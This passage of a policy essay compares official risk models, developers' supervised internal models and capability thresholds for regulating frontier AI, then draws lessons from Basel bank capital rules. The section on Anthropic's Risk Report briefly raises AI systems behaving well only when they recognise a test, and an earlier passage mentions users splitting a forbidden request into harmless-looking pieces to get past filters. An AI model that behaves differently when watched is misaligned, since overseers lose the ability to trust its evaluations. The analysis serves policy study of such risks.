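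Contracting also leaves the regulator to decide which expert to believe. Righetti's figure for added deaths was six times that of his subject experts. A consortium can explain such a gap, but an official has to choose a figure, defend it against a company that stands to lose a product, and notice when it is out of date. The regulator needs its own staff who understand the calculation well enough to reject a contractor's figure. The EU AI Office (2026) was still recruiting contract staff this summer, with a deadline of 8 September.

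## The case for developers' own risk models under supervision

A regulator that can't hire enough specialists could leave the risk calculations to the developers that already employ them. Each developer would build its own risk model, and a public body would review the model and set the acceptable level of risk.

### What a developer knows first

A developer knows how it trained its AI system, which requests its filters block, who its customers are and how often someone gets past its safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the federal government to set binding safety standards, but its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* acknowledges that developers have the deepest technical expertise.

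Developers can also update their own risk models quickly when they learn something new. Suppose a company's staff notice that users are splitting one forbidden request into twenty harmless-looking ones. Within days, the company can add this route to its risk model and lower its estimate of how well its filter works. An official risk model would omit the route until the regulator's next revision.

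A single official risk model could also discourage the search for better ones. Ziosi and colleagues find that there is no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI because the technology changes so fast. A developer has little reason to pay for a better method if the official model determines its duties.

The last argument concerns responsibility. If a disaster happens by a route that the official scenarios omit, a developer that followed the official calculation can blame the regulator, which it could not do if it had chosen the scenarios itself. This argument is weaker for the largest disasters. No company could pay for an epidemic that killed millions, so the threat of liability would reflect only part of the harm.

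The argument from knowledge also stops at the developer's own system and users, since governments may know more about attackers.

### How Europe divides the work

The EU already leaves risk modelling to developers. Independent experts including Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose systems. Companies may sign the Code to show they comply with the AI Act.

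| Measure in the Code | What the developer must do | What the developer may choose |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 Scenarios | Develop scenarios for each systemic risk | Their number and level of detail, within reason |
| 3.3 Risk modelling | Model the risk from those scenarios with state-of-the-art methods | The structure and parameters of the risk model |
| 3.4 Estimation | Estimate the probability and severity of harm | Whether to give numbers or words such as "moderate" |
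| 4.1 Acceptance | Define measurable risk tiers, add a safety margin and justify both | Where the tiers lie and how large the margin is |
| 4.2 Decision | Proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable | Whether outsiders have a say |
| 7.2 and 7.3 Reporting | Give the AI Office its reasoning, modelling results and test results | How to argue that the risk is acceptable |

Measure 4.1 requires developers to define their tiers by capability and lets them add risk estimates. A developer can therefore comply by setting ordinary capability thresholds and using its risk model only to justify where it put them. At least one tier must be above what the system has reached, so that the developer plans for the next step.

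The two developers in the hypothetical example, who estimated 2,000 and 10 added deaths, could both sign the Code and keep their own assumptions. But the AI Office would receive both reports and could ask why one developer expects ten groups of amateurs and the other a single team of scientists. It would have less to compare if they had rated the risk only as "moderate" and "low".

Regulators need staff to pursue such questions. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They expected the chapter to apply to five to 15 developers, so a unit of that size would have about seven to 20 officials per developer if it did nothing else.

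American states demand less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including risk from systems they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 also concern frameworks that developers write themselves. ARI objects that the state laws do not guarantee that a framework is adequate, and fining companies for violating their own frameworks also gives them a reason to commit to little.

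### Inside a developer's risk report

Anthropic's Risk Reports are an example of what a supervisor would have to review. Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, according to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The second, *Risk Report* (2026), appeared on 14 August and is 186 pages long. It covers misalignment (AI systems acting on aims that their developers did not intend), the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

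Anthropic expresses its overall risk ratings in words, and the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how they have changed since February. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its systems now score so highly on the best tests that those tests provide little further information.

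Only the misalignment part has a formal structure, as the post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out. Anthropic builds it from eight numbered claims. The third is that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a system's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier systems, experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, how Anthropic trained the current systems, and the results of its alignment tests. Anthropic judges that two of these make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely".

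Four moderate pieces of evidence can together support a conclusion of "very unlikely" if they are independent, but they support it much less if they share a weakness, such as AI systems behaving well whenever they recognise a test. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that its systems may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

The wording also allows reasonable readings that differ by a factor of ten. In its sixth claim, Anthropic considers it "somewhat likely" that its defences would mitigate a catastrophe from such misalignment. One reader might take the two phrases to mean a 5% chance of misalignment and a 60% chance that the defences work, which leaves a 2% chance of misalignment that the defences would not contain. Another might read them as 1% and 80%, which leaves 0.2%.

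Such reasoning often takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments that developers typically make: the system can't do the dangerous thing, controls would prevent harm even if it could, or the system is unlikely to try. Anthropic's eight claims draw on all three.

A safety case suits misalignment better than the formula for misuse, because with misalignment nobody can count attackers or measure a baseline. A reviewer can also challenge its claims one at a time. But a safety case doesn't have to produce a number, so a regulator can't add up the risk across companies or easily compare their cases. The company also writes the safety case to show that its own system is safe.

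### Who reviews it

Most of the outside review has come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and its access has varied. For Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), METR and an internal "Stress-Testing Team" could read every passage removed from the public version and commented on whether the removals were appropriate. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers of the February 2026 report saw five removed passages and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions.

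METR reviewed two parts of the August report on different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on its internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. For the part on automated research, Anthropic also shared extensive unpublished data. It could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Claude, Anthropic's own AI system, also reviewed the misalignment assessment.

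With the better access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's systems as of 15 July was low. Unlike Anthropic, METR found it plausible that the systems had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR has no power to impose its reading, and it published the review on 5 November, twelve weeks after Anthropic's report.

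The August report also corrected an earlier mistake. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months in 133 million exchanges with contractors, and downgraded its February verdict as a result. This supports the claim that developers hold information nobody else has, but it also shows that they can overlook it for months. An official risk model would not have prevented the error by itself, because if Anthropic had reported that its filters were on, the regulator's calculation would have counted them too. Under either design, someone would have had to inspect the filters to find the error.

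### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies, and Anthropic also came first there, with 34%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The 65 weighted criteria draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have scored 54%. The study covers Anthropic's policy of May 2025, not the 2026 version that introduced regular Risk Reports.

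Meta scored 41% on risk modelling, xAI 31%, and the other companies between 4% and 29%. Meta earned its score by naming threat scenarios for each catastrophe it wants to prevent, and xAI by setting out five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon. No company published the probability or severity of its scenarios. None stated the risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity, or showed in advance that its safeguards would keep risk below such a level.

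The researchers graded what companies promise in their frameworks, which may differ from what the companies do, and gave credit for having a process even if it was poor. They also advocate quantitative risk modelling. Three of the six helped write the risk management proposal that supplied the criteria, and the study's glossary recommends a numerical limit, such as less than a 1% chance per year of damage above $500 million. The low scores therefore partly measure how far companies are from an approach the researchers favour, and the researchers call their benchmark aspirational.

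A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final framework, published the next month, had no such thresholds. Google DeepMind's framework once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration, but a later version dropped the figure. Both companies could make these changes without a supervisor's consent, though neither change proves bad faith.

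### Would better review be enough?

Supporters of internal models can reply that immature practice calls for better review, not for a single official risk model. The study partly supports them. A company that matched the best score on each criterion would reach 75% on governance, which covers matters such as audits and board oversight, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good governance practices already exist and companies haven't adopted them, while good methods of risk analysis may not exist yet. If so, a public body can't adopt such methods either, but it could require better governance now. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

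But reviewers need something to judge a risk model against. ARI distinguishes between checking that a developer follows its framework and checking that the framework is good enough. Checking that a developer follows its framework requires only the framework and the company's records. To judge whether a risk model is good enough, a supervisor has to form its own view of how many attackers exist and how much an AI system helps them. It therefore needs at least a rough risk model of its own, which it could use as a non-binding benchmark.

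ARI's own plan partly avoids this difficulty because it adopts strong supervision without depending on internal risk models. Developers would write their frameworks, and the government would set minimum standards, test the AI systems and keep a standing team to examine each company, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. Developers would state their thresholds in terms of behaviour or test results, so examiners would not have to settle how many deaths a given result implies.

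Supervisory review also does little by itself to ensure that equivalent systems carry the same duties. A supervisor could ask every developer to run its risk model on the same hypothetical AI system and explain any differences in the results. If it then ordered the outliers to change their assumptions, each order would bring the internal models closer to a common one. Bank regulators have long experience that bears on whether supervisors can stop firms from skewing their internal models.

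The reply is most convincing where developers have the best information or where nobody has a settled method, as with misalignment, and least convincing for assumptions about attackers and death tolls. A public body could supply those assumptions and let each developer estimate how much its own system helps attackers. In the invented case, suppose both developers had to assume ten groups of amateurs and 100,000 deaths per success, but the first estimated an uplift of 0.2 percentage points and the second 0.1. Their results would be 2,000 and 1,000 added deaths a year instead of 2,000 and 10. Both would exceed the limit of 100, so both developers would have to withhold their systems.

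## The case for acting on capabilities without a risk model

Official risk models and supervised internal ones both need estimates of how many people will attempt an attack each year and how many others would die. Supporters of capability thresholds doubt that such estimates can be reliable enough to decide whether a company may release a product. Nobody can check them against past catastrophes, and Righetti's 90% range for yearly deaths with AI help spans a factor of about 250.

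A single figure from such a range can look more certain than it is. An official who reads that an AI system would add 12,000 deaths a year may trust the number as much as a road-accident statistic. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could use the subjectivity of risk estimates to get the results they want, "with an added veneer of plausibility". A government that wanted a domestic company to succeed could do the same with official parameters.

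A capability threshold doesn't require an estimate of deaths. Jackson and colleagues quote one from Magic, which develops AI for coding. It covers a system that would give an attacker who has the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. People who disagree about how many such attackers exist can still agree that this ability is alarming. Testers can also have students use the system to attack a replica network and count how many succeed, although someone still has to decide what a "substantial" chance is.

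Developers can act on a capability threshold quickly. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced doubts about Astra's cyber capabilities that it had reached only the night before, after a few days of evaluations. It did not have to estimate the number of attackers first.

Most developers have chosen capability thresholds, though the companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to set thresholds were free to state them as risk estimates. Of the twelve companies that had published safety policies by December 2025, nine included capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Their choice is weak evidence that capability thresholds work better, since these also let a company avoid saying how many deaths it would accept.

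### Why Koessler and colleagues put capabilities first

Koessler and colleagues reach their advice to rely mainly on capability thresholds by weighing five advantages of risk thresholds against four objections.

A risk threshold is defined directly in terms of harm to society, so developers don't waste effort on capabilities that turn out to be harmless. It measures different dangers in a common unit, so developers can spend safety money consistently across them. It also requires a company to act on an estimate rather than just record it. The threshold sets the acceptable level of risk before anyone knows the result, when a company has less reason to justify accepting more. And because it limits harm without prescribing safeguards, developers can look for cheaper or better ones.

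Koessler and colleagues qualify several of these advantages. Companies could spend consistently by estimating risks, even without a threshold. A limit fixed in advance gives companies a stronger reason to understate the risk. And if companies choose their own safeguards, the regulator has to check their risk estimates, as it would under supervised internal models.

People who favor acting on capabilities without a risk model object mainly that the model's estimates are too unreliable. Nobody understands well why AI systems fail, and a risk model can't include dangers that no one has thought of. Companies also have a reason to produce low estimates. A company could make this harder by asking separate assessors about each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, so that none of them estimates the total risk.

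Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has countless uses that its suppliers can neither foresee nor prevent. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can specify which effects count, starting with single events that cause large-scale harm. Someone still has to make moral judgments about what a life is worth and how much weight future generations deserve. Koessler and colleagues see this as a reason to start the debate early, since companies already make these judgments implicitly whenever they release a system.

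A regulator-owned risk model would address companies' incentive to produce low estimates, but it would do much less to make the estimates reliable. A public body's estimates would be uniform, but they would be more accurate only where intelligence agencies could narrow the range of plausible values.

Koessler and colleagues recommend setting a capability threshold by first setting a limit on harm, then building risk models for a few key scenarios, and finally finding the capability at which the estimated harm would exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is 100 added deaths a year, ten groups each attempt one attack a year, and a successful attack kills 100,000 people. The threshold would then be an increase of 0.01 percentage points in each attack's chance of success, which no realistic trial could detect. So whoever sets the threshold can't rely on the calculation alone. Koessler and colleagues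 would also draw on expert judgement and on principles of safe design, such as several independent layers of protection. They would even let a company keep a threshold that looks too lax given the risk estimates, if the company had good reason to distrust those estimates.

US nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to judge whether power plants need new general requirements. For AI, Koessler and colleagues would also keep risk thresholds as a backup in case a capability threshold is wrong or goes out of date. If a company's estimated risk exceeded the limit, it might have to run further evaluations or notify its board or the regulator, which could have a veto.

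A public body could own the risk model under this arrangement too. It would use the model to write and revise capability thresholds, but not to decide each case.

### How two developers word their triggers

The table paraphrases two thresholds from the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 and two from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

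| Threshold | What the AI system can do | What the developer says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Keep up filters, access controls, rewards for people who find flaws, and security controls |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need for a weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | Extend the same protections to more uses and share the most worrying routes with policymakers |
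| OpenAI, "High" cyber | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit important vulnerabilities automatically | Install effective safeguards before release and security controls during development |
| OpenAI, "Critical" cyber | Build zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks from a goal alone | Install safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release |

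OpenAI's framework was vague about the last of these duties. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* observed that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra neared the Critical threshold, and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage: isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. So a clear trigger can alert a company before it has worked out its response in detail.

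Anthropic used to attach a fixed list of controls to each level of capability, but has dropped such lists for future systems as "overly rigid". It now recommends that any developer in the industry whose system crosses one of the weapons thresholds make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The trigger is still a capability, but the developer has to justify its safeguards by their effect on risk, without having to quantify that effect. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and would prefer third parties to judge.

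Anthropic has also weakened its commitment to act. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version of its policy, the company promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now says it can't commit alone to what it recommends for the industry, because if it did, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it clearly leads every competitor. A government could correct this weakness of voluntary commitments by writing the duty to act into law.

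### Thresholds that are hard to test

The advice to rely on capabilities assumes that capability evaluations are much less uncertain than risk estimates. This is becoming less true for some capabilities. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

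Anthropic's systems cross its current threshold if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They can also cross it if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. To judge the doubling, Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, an estimate that resembles the baseline in a risk model. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and July 2026 and says it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

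### What SaferAI finds missing

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by SaferAI researchers and co-authors, objects that a developer that never measures risk can't know how much its safeguards reduce it, or whether they are sufficient. If a developer hires people to attack its filter and the filter stops 80% of dangerous requests, whether that is enough depends on how many attackers there are and how much damage the remaining 20% could do.

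They also object that standard tests treat each capability in isolation. Suppose an attack has two steps and an attacker has a 10% chance of completing each, for an overall chance of 1%. An AI system that raises one step to 30% triples the chance of success to 3%, and a system that raises both to 30% increases it ninefold to 9%. If safeguards start only when a system raises the chance of completing either step to 40%, neither system triggers them.

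Such interactions seem common in cyberattacks. The researchers built nine risk models that estimate yearly economic damage, and AI raised the estimated risk in seven. The number of attackers, the number of attempts they made, their chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed to the increase across the scenarios, and no single factor explained most of it.

A better capability threshold can deal with part of this problem. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covers the whole process from design to release. A test of that whole process would detect gains that multiply across steps, but not an increase in the number of attackers. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, so they accept the main argument for capability thresholds, at least for now.

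### The risk model inside every threshold

The same capability threshold can allow very different amounts of harm, depending on unstated assumptions. Suppose a government requires safeguards once a system raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point. If ten groups attack each year and a success kills 100,000 people, a system just under the threshold could add almost 10,000 expected deaths a year. If one group attacks each year and a success kills 10,000, it could add almost 100. A government that judges either result acceptable has used a risk model, whether or not it wrote the model down.

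Some capability thresholds make this judgement explicit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes Google DeepMind's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which refers to uplift that results in additional "expected harm at severe scale". Deciding whether a system has crossed that threshold requires estimating harm.

Revisions can also expose the hidden judgement. Anthropic's first policy imposed stricter safeguards on systems that could copy themselves and operate independently. In October 2024 the company decided that these abilities, at the level first described, did not require such safeguards. It had changed its mind about the danger, but it had never published an estimate of the risk, so outsiders could not see which assumption had changed. Jackson and colleagues say that developers' thresholds for cyberattacks are typically not based on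 specific threat models.

Defenders can reply that experts need to agree on less to set a threshold than to build a risk model. Suppose one expert expects ten attempted attacks a year that would each kill 10,000 people if they succeeded, and another expects one that would kill 100,000. They disagree tenfold on both numbers, but both conclude that raising the chance of success by one percentage point adds 1,000 expected deaths a year, so they can support the same threshold. With an official risk model, they would have to settle both numbers first.

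The exact risk estimate often doesn't matter. If a filter is worth its cost at 1,000 added deaths a year, it is also worth it at 100,000. But this argument is weaker for expensive safeguards. A company that must withhold a product can reasonably ask how much harm that would prevent, and regulators can't answer with a capability threshold alone. They also can't work out from it how far to move the threshold when hospitals or software companies improve their defences.

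### Attackers who adapt

Some critics object to applying the method to people who plan attacks. The US Department of Homeland Security once ranked biological agents by risk, using experts' fixed probabilities for terrorists' choices, such as which agent to use. In its review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, the US National Research Council (2008) advised against basing decisions on the calculation until the department had corrected its flaws. The council wanted the department to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries who choose their attacks in response to defences.

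*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) adds that terrorists research their options before they act and may know things that defenders don't. Even well-trained, unbiased experts can therefore assign probabilities that differ from the ones attackers act on.

An official table with fixed attack rates could overstate a safeguard's benefit because it doesn't account for attackers switching routes. Suppose the table assumes eight attacks a year by one route and two by another, each causing 100 expected deaths. A safeguard that blocks the first route would appear to cut expected deaths from 1,000 a year to 200. If all the attackers switch to the second route and do equally well there, expected deaths stay at 1,000.

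Attackers have already changed how they use AI. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month in early 2025. By November, Anthropic had reported an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work.

Neither the National Research Council nor Brown and Cox rejects all calculation. Brown and Cox recommend choosing defences that work under a range of assumptions about attackers. An official risk model could do this by assuming that attackers take the best route that safeguards leave open, and by testing each duty against low and high attack rates. Applying Righetti's evidence on attack rates to his example gives 4,000 to 40,000 added deaths a year. Under the invented limits described earlier, the whole range would justify filters and stronger security,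 but only figures above 10,000 would justify withholding the system. A regulator could therefore require the filters without settling the attack rate, but a ban on release would depend on that rate, which attackers can change.

Someone who rejects attack rates altogether could still estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed and how many people it would kill. The result would be close to a capability threshold with a harm estimate attached. It would not give expected deaths per year, so a government could not compare it with the yearly limits used in other industries or add up the risk from several developers.

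## Does a standard formula make firms comparable? The Basel capital rules

Since 2007, bank regulators have used both an official risk table and banks' internal models, sometimes for loans in the same bank. Researchers have compared both with what borrowers later did, so banking offers some of the best evidence on how each approach goes wrong.

A bank funds its loans partly with borrowed money, such as customers' deposits, and partly with capital, which comes mainly from its shareholders. Capital absorbs losses, so a bank with more of it is less likely to fail. But deposit insurance and the prospect of a bailout encourage banks to hold too little capital, so governments set a minimum.

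The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of regulators from many countries, agrees on international standards for that minimum. Each country then writes its own rules. In the United States, three federal agencies write them and often follow the Basel agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

### How a risk weight becomes capital

A bank's minimum capital depends on how risky its assets are. The bank multiplies the value of each asset by a percentage, its risk weight, and adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements* sets the minimum at 8% of that total. A €100 loan with a weight of 100% therefore requires €8 of capital, and one with a weight of 50% requires €4.

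A bank can get its risk weights in two ways. Under the standardised approach, it looks them up in a table that regulators set. The first Basel agreement, in 1988, had only five weights, from 0% to 100%. The second agreement introduced the internal ratings-based approach, in which the bank estimates the risk of each loan and puts its estimates into an official formula. This approach has two versions, which differ in how much the bank estimates.

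| | Standardised approach | Foundation version | Advanced version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the borrower defaults within a year | Included in the official weight | Bank | Bank |
| Share of the loan lost in a default | Included in the official weight | Regulator | Bank |
| Conversion to a risk weight | Regulator | Regulator | Regulator |
| Closest design for AI | Regulator-owned risk model | Official harm figures, developer's own uplift estimate | Internal model under supervision |

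The foundation version divides the work much as the compromise for AI described earlier would.

### Thirty-two banks rate the same borrowers

By the early 2010s, several studies had found that average risk weights varied widely between banks. Some of this variation was legitimate, because some banks lend to riskier customers. To isolate the rest, the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) gave 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions the same list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Each bank reported its risk estimates for the listed borrowers it did business with. Differences between estimates for the same borrower had to come from the banks' methods or their national supervisors' rules.

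The banks mostly agreed on which of two borrowers was riskier but disagreed on how risky each one was. Each bank estimated the share of its money it would lose if a government defaulted. For many governments, the middle half of those estimates covered a range 25 to 35 percentage points wide.

The Committee then calculated how much this affected banks' capital ratios. It assumed every bank reported capital of 10% of its risk-weighted assets, then replaced each bank's weights for these kinds of borrower with the median across the banks. For 22 of the 32 banks, the ratio stayed within one percentage point of 10%. The lowest ratio was 7.8% and the highest was 11.8%.

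These results are fairly reassuring. Of the ten banks that moved by more than one percentage point, only two had been less cautious than their peers. In data from more than 100 banks, the Committee also found that up to three quarters of the variation in average risk weights reflected differences in what the banks held.

But the exercise covered only about 40% of the banks' risk-weighted assets for credit. When the Committee assumed that the banks deviated just as much in the rest of their lending, the effect on capital ratios was much larger. A comparison with the median also can't detect an error that most banks share. If all 32 banks had halved their estimates, they would have appeared to agree just as well.

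The difference between ranking risks and estimating their size would also matter for AI. Two developers could agree that one system is more dangerous than another and still disagree on whether either would add more than 1,000 deaths a year.

The exercise also suggests that a regulator could make firms' results much more comparable by fixing only one number. The Committee gave every bank the same figure for the share lost in a default, which is the nearest thing in banking to a harm parameter. The spread of risk weights then shrank by 70% for exposures to governments, 45% for exposures to banks and about a third for exposures to companies.

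### German banks and loans that defaulted

The Basel exercise could show that banks disagreed, but not which of them were right. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares banks' estimates with outcomes, using records of which German companies defaulted. The data come from the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million, from 2008 to 2012.

Of the 1,603 German banks in the data, 45 chose to use internal models. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its own estimates and others still under the standardised approach. It reported default estimates for both.

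| | Loans still under the official table | Loans under the bank's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 1.9–2.6% | 2.1–3.0% |
| Average interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The estimates that had no effect on capital were about right in the first year and slightly too high after that, while those that determined capital were too low in all five years. The recession of 2008 and 2009 can't easily explain this, because the same banks' other estimates were not too low during it. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew which loans were riskier.

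The two sets of loans might have gone to different kinds of company. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks in the same year, where only one bank's estimate counted towards its capital. The estimates that counted were 22 to 29% lower.

Banks underestimated default risk most where doing so saved them the most capital. In the official formula, required capital rises most steeply with risk for the safest borrowers, so underestimating their risk saves the most. Among the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, the average estimated default rate was 0.06% and the actual rate was 0.53%, almost nine times as high. Among the quarter rated riskiest, the actual rate was only 1.2 times the estimate. Banks that were short of capital also gave lower estimates for the same company than banks with plenty. If the formula had used actual default rates, the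 banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%.

This happened under close supervision. A bank had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years before supervisors would approve it, and then had to validate the model every year. The approved models were slightly better than the others at telling risky borrowers from safe ones, so supervisors seem to have picked good models, but the models' estimates of the level of risk were still inaccurate.

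Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud. They found no significant drop in the estimates for existing customers when a portfolio moved to the new approach. The error was concentrated in new loans. As of 2010, estimates for loans granted in the year after the reform understated defaults by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans granted the year before. One explanation is that loan officers stopped recording unfavourable impressions that nobody could verify, such as doubts about a company's managers. Staff at an AI developer could drift towards reassuring figures in the same way.

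The evidence comes from one country, though Behn and colleagues cite three other papers with similar findings in different settings. Behn and colleagues saw the same pattern under both versions of the internal approach, but it was much stronger under the advanced one. When regulators set more of the numbers, the problem seems to have shrunk but not disappeared. A developer that estimated only its own system's uplift would still have an incentive to choose a low figure.

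### What the official table got wrong

In Germany, hardly any companies had an external credit rating, so the official weight for almost every company was 100%. A bank that used the table needed €8 of capital for each €100 of unsecured lending, however sound the borrower was. Behn and colleagues published figures that let us compare this flat charge with the banks' own estimates.

| Capital per €100 of unsecured lending | Flat weight of 100% | Banks' own estimates | Actual default rates in the official formula |
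|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of loans rated safest | €8.0 | €1.9 | €6.1 |
| Second quarter | €8.0 | €3.9 | €7.8 |
| Third quarter | €8.0 | €6.7 | €9.4 |
| Quarter rated riskiest | €8.0 | €13.5 | €14.3 |

For three of the four groups, the flat weight is closer than the banks' own estimates to what actual defaults would have justified, but for the riskiest loans it is far too low. A bank that lent only to the riskiest quarter would report the same capital ratio as one that lent only to the safest quarter, although it would need more than twice as much capital. The table makes ratios comparable in that the same loan produces the same number at every bank, but two banks with the same ratio can carry very different risks.

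Banks can take advantage of this because, within a single category, a riskier loan earns more interest and needs no extra capital. Critics soon raised this objection to the 1988 agreement, and it was a main reason for introducing internal models.

Official risk weights can also be too low for a whole category of assets. Mortgage-backed securities, bonds that pay out from bundles of home loans, were at the centre of the 2008 crisis. In a 2011 argument cited by Behn and colleagues, the economist Viral Acharya said that low risk weights made these bonds attractive to banks and so helped make them important to the whole financial system.

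Behn and colleagues found that banks that adopted the internal approach increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, especially to companies with low estimated risk, for which capital charges were lowest. This shows that banks respond to capital charges, which makes the criticism of the table plausible, but the study doesn't measure how much lending shifted because of the table.

Banks that can choose between the official table and their own models could benefit by using whichever requires less capital for each kind of asset. Government debt is an example. In the 2013 exercise, 20 banks' own estimates implied higher average weights for governments than the official table did. German rules allowed banks to keep using the table for government debt permanently, even if they used internal models for everything else.

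If a weight is too high, business may instead move to lenders outside the rules. US banks currently apply a flat 50% weight to ordinary first mortgages, whether the loan covers half the value of the house or most of it. In March 2026, regulators proposed varying the weight with the share of the value covered. According to Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), the wider reform of mortgage and consumer lending aims partly to reduce the incentive to move such lending out of regulated banks.

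### The settlement of 2017

In *Finalising Basel III* (2017), the Basel Committee still thought that internal models should measure risk more accurately than official tables. But it acknowledged that banks had an incentive to minimise their risk weights, and that nobody could reliably model assets that rarely default. It therefore let banks keep more discretion for some kinds of risk than for others.

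| Type of asset or risk | What a bank may still estimate |
|---|---|
| Loans to consumers | Chance of default and size of loss |
| Loans to smaller companies | Chance of default and size of loss |
| Loans to banks and to large companies | Chance of default only |
| Shares | Nothing |
| Operational risk | Nothing, but its past losses count |

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. It includes fines for misconduct, which had cost some banks more than the capital they held for such losses. The Committee replaced all existing methods, including banks' own models, with one formula that combines a measure of the bank's income with its losses over ten years. The result still reflects each bank's record, but an auditor can verify past losses, which nobody could do with a forecast.

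For the models that remained, the Committee introduced minimum values for the estimates and a limit on the total benefit, called the output floor. A bank's risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standardised approaches would give. Suppose a bank's own models give 50 and the standardised approaches give 100:

| | Risk-weighted assets | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's own models | 50 | 4.0 |
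| Standardised approaches | 100 | 8.0 |
| With the floor | 72.5 | 5.8 |

The bank must hold 5.8, which is 45% more than its own models require but still less than the official table would demand.

The floor applies to the bank's total, not to each kind of asset. In the Basel Committee's example, the internal models give a total of 76 and the standardised approaches give 140, so the floor raises the total to 101.5. For one class of assets in that bank, the internal result is 5 and the standardised result is 32, and this gap can remain as long as the total is high enough.

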